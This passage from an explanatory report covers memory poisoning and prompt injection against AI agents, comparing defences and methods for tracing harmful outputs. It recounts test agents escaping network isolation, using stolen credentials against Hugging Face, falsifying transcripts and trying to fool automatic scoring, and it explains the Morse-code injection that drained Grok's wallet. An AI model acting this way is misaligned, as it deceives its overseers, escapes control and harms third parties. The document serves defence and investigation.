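Many filters scan documents for planted instructions before the agent reads them. They miss plausible false facts more often than planted commands because, as Dash and colleagues point out, such a fact looks harmful only when compared with what the agent is authorized to store and act on.

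False alarms are also a problem. PromptArmor, the best of the four filters tested, caught 68% of the memory attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Suppose one in a thousand documents reaching a company is hostile. Out of 100,000 documents, the filter would catch 68 of the 100 hostile ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its alerts would be genuine. DataFilter, another of the four, caught 23% of attacks and flagged 53% of harmless inputs, which is worse than flagging documents at random.

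Other tests found the same gap between commands and statements. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for injections, it caught 85% of the planted messages phrased as orders but 6% of those phrased politely or as facts. In *Utility Under Attack*, Arulnidhi Karunanidhi planted ordinary false sentences in an agent's memory, such as a wrong number of music playlists. A four-stage filter that caught 83% of indirect injections blocked none of the 360 false memories, which made up 1.2% of the store and cut the agent's accuracy on a standard memory test from 85% to 30%.

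Dash and colleagues conclude that the defence belongs at the point where the agent saves a memory. Torres and colleagues built a defence there, with several levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model scores each candidate memory from 0 to 1 for its future usefulness (u), its reliability (r), how trustworthy its origin is (o) and how closely it resembles an instruction (t). The software saves the memory only if

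0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6.

The formula fails on the paper's own example, an outsider's email claiming that a colleague has a new address. Under the scoring guide, contact information has a t of 0.1 and an untrusted email has an o of 0.2, so t(1 − o) is 0.08, far below the limit. If the model rates the address as essential (u = 1) but unreliable (r = 0), the first quantity is 0.6 and the agent stores the false address. Like the filters, the formula treats instructions as dangerous and facts as safe. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents at this level still stored between 70% and 84% of the planted memories.

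The strictest level rejects any memory that scores badly for its potential to do harm, whatever form it takes. A second model then checks whether the attack has manipulated the first. With three of the four language models, agents stored 15% of the planted memories on average, and an extra screen on retrieved memories brought overall attack success below 12%. With the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, agents stored 77% of the planted memories, though the extra screen reduced overall attack success to 20%.

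This protection only slightly reduced how closely answers matched the correct ones. With one memory system, A-MEM, the score for this fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most models. However, Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence, and the result on Kimi K2.6 shows how much difference that knowledge can make.

An operator could instead store everything and rank memories from untrusted sources lower at retrieval. Karunanidhi's own product did this, and its original setting had no measurable effect. A trusted label could make up for a difference in similarity of at most 0.175, but the false memories had gained 0.32 by echoing the wording of the question. A heavier penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a store where most untrusted content was harmless. When the correct answers themselves came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4%,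 because the penalty shut out all untrusted content, true or false. A penalty that heavy would not suit a purchasing assistant that has to learn prices from suppliers' websites.

Some defences generate their own rules after an attack, and an attacker can exploit this. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who provokes a genuine harmful episode so that the defence generates a rule that is too broad. The rule blocks the original attack, but it also keeps blocking legitimate work.

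### Keeping outside text from choosing the actions

All these measures depend on a model or filter recognising that something is wrong. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents outside text from choosing the agent's actions even if nobody recognises the attack. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the office manager asks her assistant to pay the week's invoices.

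1. A first model reads the manager's request, but no invoices, and writes a short program: fetch the invoices, extract the supplier, amount and account number from each, and pay. Text in an invoice can't add a step, because the program already exists when the invoice arrives.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. It passes each invoice to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the requested details.
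3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The account number carries a label showing that it came from an outsider's email.
4. Before each payment, a rule written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or blocks the action. If the company's rule is that account numbers must come from its own supplier records, the interpreter blocks the payment.

The labels are a version of the capabilities that Hardy came to prefer for the compiler at Tymshare. They are needed because an attack can still make the second model return a false account number, even though that model can't start an action.

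CaMeL's protection depends on what the operator chooses to trust. The design treats the user's request and the output of some tools as trusted. If the candle company had also treated the assistant's memory as trusted, the note about pre-approved invoices could still have removed the need for the finance director's approval. Karunanidhi points out that this kind of defence limits the effects of untrusted data but doesn't stop an agent from believing a false statement. The rule about account numbers would still have saved the money, because the attacker's account was not in the supplier records.

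Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole program before any of it runs. In their example, a security team requires approval to isolate a computer from the network. Their system rejects a plan that omits the approval step and sends the first model instructions for repairing it.

CaMeL can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares defences on a set of newly generated attacks, which succeeded in 17.5% of cases with no defence, 7.5% with PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent retained 90% of its usefulness with PromptArmor and 27.5% with CaMeL. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. The difference in usefulness is too large to be chance.

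Some of these losses may come from incomplete tool descriptions. CaMeL's first model has to write its program before it sees any tool's output, so it needs to know the output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the tool descriptions in two common test environments didn't specify the format, and that CaMeL needed it to be reasonably useful. An operator can add this information with modest effort, once for each set of tools.

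Agents that control a computer through its screen are harder to protect in this way. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the adapted design used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and 6.6 times as many with an extra layer that cross-checks what the screen shows. A fake cookie banner got past that layer too, because the checks couldn't tell it from a real one without harming ordinary use.

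### Limiting the damage

None of these defences can rule out an attack. The operator, however, chooses the agent's tools and permissions, so it can limit what a successful attack does. The candle company could have required a phone call to the supplier before the first payment to any new account. The call would take a few minutes per supplier, require no judgement from the model, and also catch an ordinary false invoice.

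The company's £2,000 limit applied to each invoice separately, so an attacker who got n invoices paid before anyone noticed could take up to £2,000 × n. A monthly limit for each supplier would also have capped the total.

Fixed checks outside the model also did best in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested attempts to extract secrets from models. A filter on the model's output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. Combining several defences that relied on the model still allowed some leaks, but the worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, compared with at least 0.9 when each of those defences was used alone. Such a filter suits secrets that the operator can list in advance, but it would not detect a wrong bank account without a list of the right ones.

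Limits on an agent's actions can also fail to help. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two ways of restricting agents that work through a command line, one modelled on CaMeL and one called Progent. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the test recorded it. These results apply only to the versions built for the command line. One likely reason is that a single command-line tool can do so many things that an agent allowed to use it is barely restricted.

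### What users notice

An operator can also require the user's approval for risky actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of such requests, which proves little by itself because most requests are harmless. In a more direct test, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

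Human approval added almost nothing to the classifier. The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake. Anthropic was also comparing them with its own product. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and a payment that matches a stored rule is much harder to spot.

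Users are more critical when an agent asks them to approve a whole plan. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, though many rejections were probably about quality rather than safety. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that attention alone may not be enough. In that study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden faults were often highly confident, and some participants misread visible evidence of a fault.

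Reviewing stored memories demands more of users, because most products don't prompt them to look. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares eleven programming agents, of which only Google's Gemini CLI puts proposed memories in an inbox for the user to review before they take effect. An inbox like this would at least have shown a manager the sentence "This supplier's invoices are pre-approved", though it would not have helped if she thought the sentence sounded right.

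Even an agent that detects a planted rule may leave the user to delete it. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, planted hostile rules in the memory files of Claude Code and Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed a rule to recommend a particular credit card. In one example it identified the rule as a likely injection and offered to delete it. The rule was still in the file after nine of ten runs. If the user doesn't respond to the offer, the rule stays for the next session, which may use a weaker model. GPT-5.2 did worse with a planted instruction to install a vulnerable software package. It copied the instruction into the project's most trusted file and left the installation to the user.

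Users bear some of the blame if they ignore a specific warning, but much less if they approve one more routine-looking request after fifty harmless ones, because developers and operators know how people respond to such requests.

### The operator's reply

Operators can object that they depend on a product they can't inspect. *INFUSE* supports this objection, because the only added defence that measurably improved security was built into the model. Operators also can't use some promising tools. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. With as few as 125 training documents, these classifiers separated hostile documents from harmless ones far better than chance. An operator that rents a model through its developer's service can't see those numbers, so it has to rely on the developer's published tests, which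 may not resemble its own use.

The objection is weaker for the software around the model. GPT-5.5 was highly vulnerable in one company's setup and almost immune in another's, so whoever builds the setup can greatly influence the result, even without seeing inside the model. OpenAI builds it for ChatGPT, and the operator builds it for a custom-built agent.

The objection is weakest for permissions. The candle company couldn't have predicted how its model would treat one sentence in a supplier's terms, but it did know that the assistant could send up to £2,000 to an account it had never paid before. If the company had bought the assistant as a finished product with no setting for payments to new accounts, the seller decided to allow those payments, and the company's part was connecting the assistant to the bank.

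## Can an investigator trace a harmful output to its source?

An investigator has to know what happened before deciding whose precautions failed, and finding out can take three separate searches. Text attribution is the search for the passage in the agent's context that caused the output. The shop owner whose agent sent three refunds to a stranger needs this, because she knows whose agent it was but not why it paid. Agent attribution is the search for the operator's account. A website owner needs this when they have a full record of what an intruding agent did but don't know who was running it. The third search is for the person who planted the text, who may have no connection with the operator or the victim.

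### Running the step again

Asking the agent why it acted is quick but unreliable. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hijacked model can invent a reason that makes the harmful action look legitimate. A better method is to give the same model the same context without a suspect passage and check whether it still takes the same action. AttriGuard does something similar as a defence while the agent is working. An investigator can do it afterwards if the operator has kept the whole context.

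Whenever the agent proposes to use a tool, AttriGuard sends the model a second version of the context. The user's request and the agent's earlier actions stay the same, because small differences in earlier steps could add up and change the result for reasons unrelated to the outside text. A language model rewrites only the tool results, keeping the facts but making the wording less forceful. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, turns commands into reports of what was requested, and tones down claims that one thing requires another.

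If the model still proposes the same action, AttriGuard allows it. If the model no longer proposes that tool, AttriGuard blocks the action. If it proposes the same tool with different details, such as another recipient, a separate model judges whether the original action still fits the user's request.

He and colleagues define what such a test is trying to measure. Let p be the probability that the agent proposes an action in its real context, and p₀ the probability when outside text can supply facts but cannot steer the agent. The control effect of the outside text on that action is

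log p − log p₀.

If the agent proposes a payment 60% of the time with the real text and 10% of the time without the text's steering influence, the control effect is log 6, or about 1.8. If the text makes no difference, the effect is zero. Companies that sell access to models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the agent without that influence and checks whether it still proposes the action.

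In tests on four models, AttriGuard stopped every attack that didn't adapt to it, but agents using it completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks and used about twice as many tokens. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's program before it reads any outside text, also stopped every attack in this comparison, but it reduced the agents' usefulness by about 20% and used five times as many tokens. Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and could keep refining their text succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with at least 29.5% against the other defences that He and colleagues tested this way.

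The method is less suited to false facts, because the rewriting keeps them. An agent that pays an invoice because its notes say the supplier has approval would probably propose the same payment with either the original or the rewritten text. AttriGuard also rewrites only what the tools return, so a stored note that the software loads into the system prompt, as Hermes does, would appear unchanged in both versions. He et al. exclude cases in which the user hands a decision over to outside text, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that strangers can edit. In such a case the list does cause the action, as the user requested.

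*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to deal with text that takes over an agent gradually. Each time a tool, a search or the memory returns something, AgentSentry restores a saved copy of the agent's state and runs the next step in four versions that vary the user's request and the returned content. None of the replayed actions takes effect. AgentSentry then combines the scores from several neighbouring steps, because each step may look inconclusive on its own. If the action depends on the outside content, AgentSentry removes the instructions from that content, keeps the facts and lets the agent continue.

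No attack succeeded against the defence in its main tests, which used three models, and the agents still completed 76% of their tasks while under attack. The defence raised false alarms on 2.06% to 5.15% of the benchmark's harmless tasks, or about two to five of just under a hundred for each model. That is a small drawback for a live defence, but an investigator who replayed a month of ordinary actions to find the harmful one would have many false alarms to rule out.

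### When either of two notes is enough

Replay can also miss a guilty passage entirely. Suppose the candle company's assistant pays a second false invoice in May. By then its memory could hold both the original note about pre-approved invoices and its own record that an earlier payment went through. Call these notes A and B, and suppose either is enough to make it pay. Let v be 1 if the assistant pays with a given set of notes in its context and 0 if it doesn't:

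v(none) = 0, v(A) = 1, v(B) = 1, v(A and B) = 1.

An investigator who removes A finds that the assistant still pays because of B, so A's score is

v(A and B) − v(B) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Removing B gives the same result. Both notes score zero, so the investigator might conclude that the memory had nothing to do with the payment.

Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing joint gains, avoid this by averaging each note's contribution over every order in which the notes could be added. A raises v from 0 to 1 if it is added first and adds nothing if it is added after B, so its average contribution is one half. The same is true of B.

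However, each note's Shapley value is also one half in the opposite case, where the assistant pays only if both notes are present. For example, an attacker might plant one note saying that a bulletin lists approved suppliers and another saying that the bulletin lists this supplier. An investigator can tell the two cases apart by also testing each note alone.

| Test applied to one of the two notes | Either note is enough | Both notes are needed |
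|---|---|---|
| Remove it and keep the other | 0 | 1 |
| Keep it and remove the other | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

If the harmful output requires both notes, deleting one makes the agent safe, but if either note is enough, the operator has to find and delete both.

Fifty notes have 2⁵⁰ subsets, about a thousand trillion, so practical versions of the Shapley method test only a sample of them. AttriGuard avoids the problem of duplicates by weakening all the tool results at once, but this shows only that something in them caused the action. An investigator still has to find which passage it was.

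### Using the model's attention

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's attention weights to trace a harmful output, instead of changing the model's input many times. A language model calculates these weights as it produces each token, and they set how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation. AttnTrace feeds the context and the harmful output back through a model and scores each passage by the attention weights linking the output to that passage.

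A plain average over the passage works poorly for two reasons. First, much of the attention goes to a few tokens, such as full stops, so the rest add mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five tokens with the highest weights. Second, several planted passages may push towards the same output, which also made replay fail, and they then share the attention between them. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much attention any one token can receive, which is 1/m in the extreme case where m planted tokens look identical to the model. To reduce this effect, AttnTrace scores 30 random samples of the context, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the results. With three planted passages, an average sample contains 1.2 of them, so they compete less for attention.

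Wang and colleagues compared methods on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the attacker's instruction appeared five times in a long context. In the other, the attacker had written five false texts for each question. Each method picked five passages as the most responsible. The table shows the share of those passages that the attacker had planted and the average time per case.

| Method | Repeated instruction | False texts |
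|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 22%, 2 seconds | 68%, 1 second |
| Remove each passage in turn | 17%, 192 seconds | 27%, 27 seconds |
| Test each passage alone | 94%, 4 seconds | 77%, 2 seconds |
| Shapley values, from a sample | 68%, 456 seconds | 75%, 146 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 99%, 22 seconds | 95%, 8 seconds |

Removing one passage at a time did very badly, as the calculation with two notes predicts, because the remaining copies still produced the attacker's output. Testing each passage alone did well because any one planted passage was enough to produce that output. It should do much worse when passages work only together. Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on this case, using one text that credited a false claim to a magazine and another that told the model to follow the magazine. AttnTrace found 99% of the planted passages, in about nine seconds per case.

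The researchers also tested AttnTrace on an agent's memory. Using the AgentPoison attack described earlier, they planted three records, each tied to a trigger phrase, in the memory of an agent that answers questions about health records. The agent retrieved 50 records for each question. AttnTrace identified the planted ones with high accuracy, and the attack no longer worked once the researchers removed the records it returned. But AttnTrace returns five records by default, so at least two of them must have been legitimate. It ranks passages by influence and doesn't test whether they are malicious. It would return five even for a harmless output, so a person has to read them.

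Operators who rent a model can't see its attention weights. Wang and colleagues therefore run the trace on Llama 3.1 8B, whichever model produced the output. In the test with hidden instructions, tracing GPT-5's outputs with Llama found 92% of the planted passages. Removing the five passages it identified cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero.

These results are encouraging, but the planted texts in these tests mostly state the attacker's chosen answer outright, which makes the link to the output fairly easy to find. A false note that affects a decision indirectly, such as by making a supplier seem trustworthy, would probably be harder to trace with a substitute model. The substitute also shows what influenced Llama, which may differ from what influenced the original model.

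AttnTrace is well suited to finding instructions hidden in academic papers. A newspaper investigation had found that researchers at 14 universities hid text in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI systems. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini review one such paper, 18,350 words long, and the model strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the paper's passages by their influence on the review, and the top-ranked passage contained the hidden instruction.

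### How memory breaks the trail

These methods search the context the agent had when it produced the output. After a memory attack, they can find at most the stored note, because the hostile page is no longer in that context. The investigator then has to search the session in which the agent wrote the note for the text that led to it. If each search finds the right text 90% of the time, both succeed about 81% of the time. If the agent has rewritten the note once since then, the investigator needs a third search, and the figure falls to about 73%.

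Compaction makes this worse, because a summary can drop the source of a statement. Fei and colleagues also recorded summaries returning to the context as user messages. A replay that keeps the user's messages fixed and weakens everything else would therefore leave an attacker's claim in the summary intact, and the resulting action would look like something the user wanted.

The original page may also have changed, as the box supplier's did. A web archive may not hold the version the agent saw, so the reliable copy is the one in the operator's session log.

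Even if the investigator has every document, the agent may act differently each time it runs, because software normally picks each token partly at random. Suppose an assistant pays a suspect invoice in 60% of runs when given a false note, and in 10% of runs without it. A single replay without the note has a 10% chance of showing a payment, which would suggest that the note made no difference. A single replay with the note has a 40% chance of showing no payment. The investigator has to run both versions many times and compare how often the payment occurs.

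The answer is then a probability. If the note never discourages a payment, the share of payments that would not have happened without it is

1 − p₀/p = 1 − 0.1/0.6 ≈ 83%.

The note is therefore very probably the cause of any particular payment, but for about one in six the assistant would have paid anyway.

Replaying an incident also requires the model that caused the harm, and developers replace their models every few months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and read complete transcripts. After a delay of weeks, an ordinary operator may find that the exact version it used is no longer available.

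### Whose agent was it?

Text attribution starts with an agent that somebody already controls, but in July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, had to start with an intruder it couldn't identify.

The intruder was a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the internal server that supplied them with software packages, and were able to reach the internet from 8 July.

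The agents suspected that Hugging Face held material related to their tests. They used login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed, along with flaws in its systems, to run their own code on 41 of its production machines between 11 and 13 July. They also downloaded four private code repositories. This was not a prompt injection, because nobody had planted instructions for them, but a victim of a hijacked agent would have the same difficulty finding out whose agent it was.

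Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an attack that the company had detected, stopped and partly reconstructed. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and had reported the intrusion to the police, but it still didn't know which model was behind the attack, or whether a company hosted the model or the attacker ran it independently. Commercial models refused to analyse the logs, which were full of real attack commands, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

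The agents were hard to trace because they used a container (an isolated workspace) belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as a relay, stored stolen material in somebody else's account on another service, and sent some requests through a public website that takes screenshots. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. The company rebuilt them from logs that the agents had left in a code sandbox and matched them against its own records. It used GLM-5.2 to help decode most of the commands that the agents had split up and encrypted.

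OpenAI had the rest of the evidence. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the company's internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 17 July, after reading about Hugging Face's intrusion, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Two days later a new alert about OpenAI's internal systems led it to investigate, but at first nothing linked the alert to Hugging Face.

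On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in the storage account that the agents had used, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because it knew an intruder had taken them. It told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These three matches connected the cases a week after the last action that Hugging Face recorded, but they depended on traces that the agents happened to leave. If the agents had used fresh accounts and had not revealed the server's address, Hugging Face's logs might have contained nothing that pointed to OpenAI.

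Finding the operator didn't explain why the agents had carried out the attack. When OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July, it said the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a somewhat different account, based on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own records.

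### Planting markers in the developer's logs

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hugging Face case to illustrate a general problem, which is that neither the victim nor the company hosting the model can link an agent's actions to an account on its own. The victim sees what the agent does, but not the model or account behind it. The hosting company, usually the model's developer, sees every request and the account that sent it, but not what the agent then does in the world. Police and companies can solve individual cases by combining records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, but each case takes a separate investigation.

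Their solution is to put something recognisable in front of the agent and look for it on the other side:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, for instance a reference code in a reply to a suspicious message.
2. It notes when the agent read the marker.
3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to the companies that host models.
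4. Each company searches its logs for that window and finds the accounts whose requests contained the marker.

The company can then warn or suspend the account holder, or give the details to investigators with the proper legal authority. It does not have to show anyone its other customers' conversations.

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when the agents' operators weren't trying to hide. The search recovered every code that Chocron and colleagues put into a conversation. Placement matters more when agents process web pages before sending them to a model. Codes in visible text usually got through, even when another language model extracted the page's content first.

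A hijacked agent belongs in this group, since its operator has nothing to hide and probably wants to know. A malicious operator could destroy the codes by having software rewrite everything before the model reads it, but this also makes the agent worse. In a set of hacking exercises, the agent's success rate fell from 46% to 27% when a filter removed anything that looked like an identifying code, and to 9% when the filter looked specifically for planted markers.

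For operators who do this, Chocron and colleagues use features of meaning instead of exact words, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a way of speaking. They pick a few features at random from a list, keep the choice secret, and count a session as a match if enough of them appear. A list of 30 features gives 142,506 possible sets of five. The table shows how often the search found a marked session when they planted five features and required three or four to match.

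| Setting | No attempt to hide | Operator rephrases all input | Operator rewrites every feature on the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false match rate, in the last column, is the main weakness. If a developer has 10,000 conversations under way during the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the correct one. A stricter test, which requires six of nine features to match, cuts this to about 20 but finds the right conversation only 79% of the time. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for staff to review, and it would be poor grounds for suspending anyone automatically. An exact code avoids this problem because a long random code is very unlikely to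 appear in anybody else's session.

The experiments used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and practice targets, and didn't search any developer's real logs. The method works only if a company hosts the model, so it can't find an agent whose operator runs the model independently, a possibility that Hugging Face could not rule out in its July disclosure. It also relies on the developer to keep logs and search them honestly. The agent must read the marker, so investigators have to reach an agent that is still active or guess where it will go next. If the marker is an exact code, ordinary compaction can erase it before the agent's next request.

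The attack had stopped by 13 July, so Hugging Face could not have planted anything after that date. But Chocron and colleagues also accept any long enough piece of text that the agent has read and nobody else would have. A victim can therefore search for its own data, such as a stolen password or an internal file name, if it knows roughly when the agent saw that data. Matching the stolen credentials on 20 July was a manual version of this search.

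If the agent was hijacked, tracing it successfully leads to the account of an operator who is also a victim. That operator's logs contain the agent's context, so finding the account (agent attribution) is often how an outsider gets the records needed to identify the text that caused the output (text attribution).

### Who planted the text?

By this stage, the investigator may have the hostile page or email and the time at which the agent read it. The page's owner may not know about the attack, just as the box supplier didn't. The rest is mostly conventional detective work, using the website's access logs, the route an email took or the editing history of a shared document.

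The attacker's aim is often the best lead. An instruction that diverts money has to include an account to receive it, and Zscaler's researchers examined the payments into one attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. A note that promotes a company makes that company a suspect, but anyone could plant a note praising a competitor to get it into trouble. An instruction that only makes the agent destroy files, or send data to a public website where anyone can collect it, may identify nobody.

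### Records that would make tracing easier

Most of these difficulties arise because nobody kept the necessary records. For memory attacks, the most useful addition would be a source label on every stored note, giving the web address or sender, the date, the session and a copy of the passage that the note came from. The investigator could then look up a note's origin without a second search. Ordinary software should write these labels instead of the model, because Xu and colleagues found that models lose sources when they write notes. The labels also have to survive compaction, so each summary or merged note would need to carry the labels of everything that went into it, which can become a long list.

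Logs are useful only if the agent can't change them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts, so they worked on ways to falsify them and learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The data METR received was also missing some of the agents' communication.

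One standard protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the number. Each log entry eᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Altering an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who has kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere can detect the change. This doesn't help if the entry was false from the start, as it was with the agents' trick. To catch that, the operator needs a second record from a system the agent doesn't control, such as the server that carried out the command. In its reconstruction, Hugging Face could compare the agents' own logs with those of its platform.

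Operators also have to keep logs long enough. Amazon's service can keep a session summary for up to 365 days. If an operator deletes its session logs after 30 days, and a false note is equally likely to do harm on any day of that year, the log has a 92% chance of being gone when the harm occurs. Keeping every session for a year would be expensive and store a lot of private information. Keeping only the source passage for as long as the note exists would cost far less and preserve the most important part. Developers' logs have a similar limit, because Chocron and colleagues expect the data for their feature-based search to stay in a short-lived store. If a victim reports an attack late, it may be possible to search only for exact text.

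Finally, each agent could have its own identity. Many of OpenAI's test agents shared one Artifactory login, so the login alone could not show which agent had done what. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work in early July, after agents had used it to gain administrator rights. If every agent had its own credentials and presented them to the services it used, a website owner could report a misbehaving agent directly to its operator. This would work well for hijacked agents, because the operator is honest and the agent still logs in as itself. It would have helped Hugging Face much less, because the agents that attacked it used other people's credentials.

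## Which party caused the harm when several made it possible?

The parties to an incident can disagree about who caused the loss even when most of the facts are public. On 4 May 2026 somebody had Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, decode a Morse code message on the social network X. Grok's public reply contained a payment order. Bankr, a separate agent that trades and sends cryptocurrency for X users, carried it out and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to a stranger. Estimates of their value at the time range from about $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker, xAI, Bankr and X each contributed something the theft needed.

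### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

xAI did not set up Grok's wallet. Bankr automatically creates one for any X account that deals with its bot, and ties it to that account. In March 2025 a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr's bot took the reply as a request to launch it. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that an account then had to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens before it could launch anything. Grok's wallet held too few, so somebody from Bankr's community sent it the tokens it needed. From the start, then, a stranger could give Grok's account new powers by sending it something.

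Within a week, the wallet collected over half a million dollars in fees from trades in DRB and 16 later tokens. The first attempt to take the money came on launch day, when a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH (Ethereum's currency) in fees, according to *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025). Bankr responded by ignoring everything Grok posted. Its founder, known as Deployer, told The Block that nobody had built Grok to manage a wallet responsibly.

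Bankr later rewrote its agent without the block, which was meant to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Deployer acknowledged this after the May theft, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs what happened on 4 May. Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club membership token, which expanded the transfers the wallet could make. The attacker posted the Morse code, and Grok replied with the decoded text in plain English, addressed to Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's holder. The attacker's post has since disappeared, so its contents are known only from other people's descriptions. The payment is easy to confirm because it is recorded on Base, the public ledger that Bankr uses. John cites the entry in *A Free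 NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* and reports that the thief sold the stolen tokens almost immediately.

Accounts differ on who supplied the membership token. John, BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* report that the attacker sent it as a gift. CryptoSlate writes that the attacker found it already in the wallet, and The Insider, a Russian news site, repeats this. More reports support the gift, though several of those may rely on the same posts on X. The ledger should show who sent the token.

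Deployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. A group called the DRB Task Force objects to this account. It says the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community obtained the attacker's personal details, and it calls the episode theft.

### The but-for test

The usual first test of causation is to ask whether the loss would have happened but for a party's act. Without the attacker's post, there would have been no order. Without Grok's reply, Bankr's bot would have had nothing to obey. If Bankr had kept its block or never created the wallet, the tokens would have stayed where they were. X carried the posts and let automated accounts read and answer one another. (xAI bought X in March 2025, so the two are separate here by function, not ownership.)

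All four parties pass the but-for test, but so do many people nobody would blame, such as the user who asked Grok for a token name and the traders whose fees filled the wallet. The test separates causes from things that made no difference, but it doesn't rank the causes.

Calculating shares of blame doesn't help much either, because the shares depend on how one divides up the events, and that shouldn't affect how much a thief is to blame. If the loss required all four parties, Shapley values give each of them a quarter. Counting acts instead of parties changes the result. The attacker sent a gift and wrote a post, Grok replied, X carried the messages, and Bankr created the wallet, removed the block and obeyed the reply. Bankr is responsible for three of these seven acts (43%) and the attacker for two (29%). If the membership token was already in the wallet, there are only six acts, and the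 attacker's share falls to 17%. Bankr could also argue that removing the block and obeying Grok were really one act, which would change the figures again.

The but-for test also misses some causes. Either of the candle company's two notes was enough to make its assistant pay, so neither note passes the test. In 1985, the legal theorist Richard Wright proposed a broader test, under which a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Both notes are causes under this test. In the Grok theft, Wright's test gives the same long list of causes as the but-for test, because every step was necessary.

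### Intent

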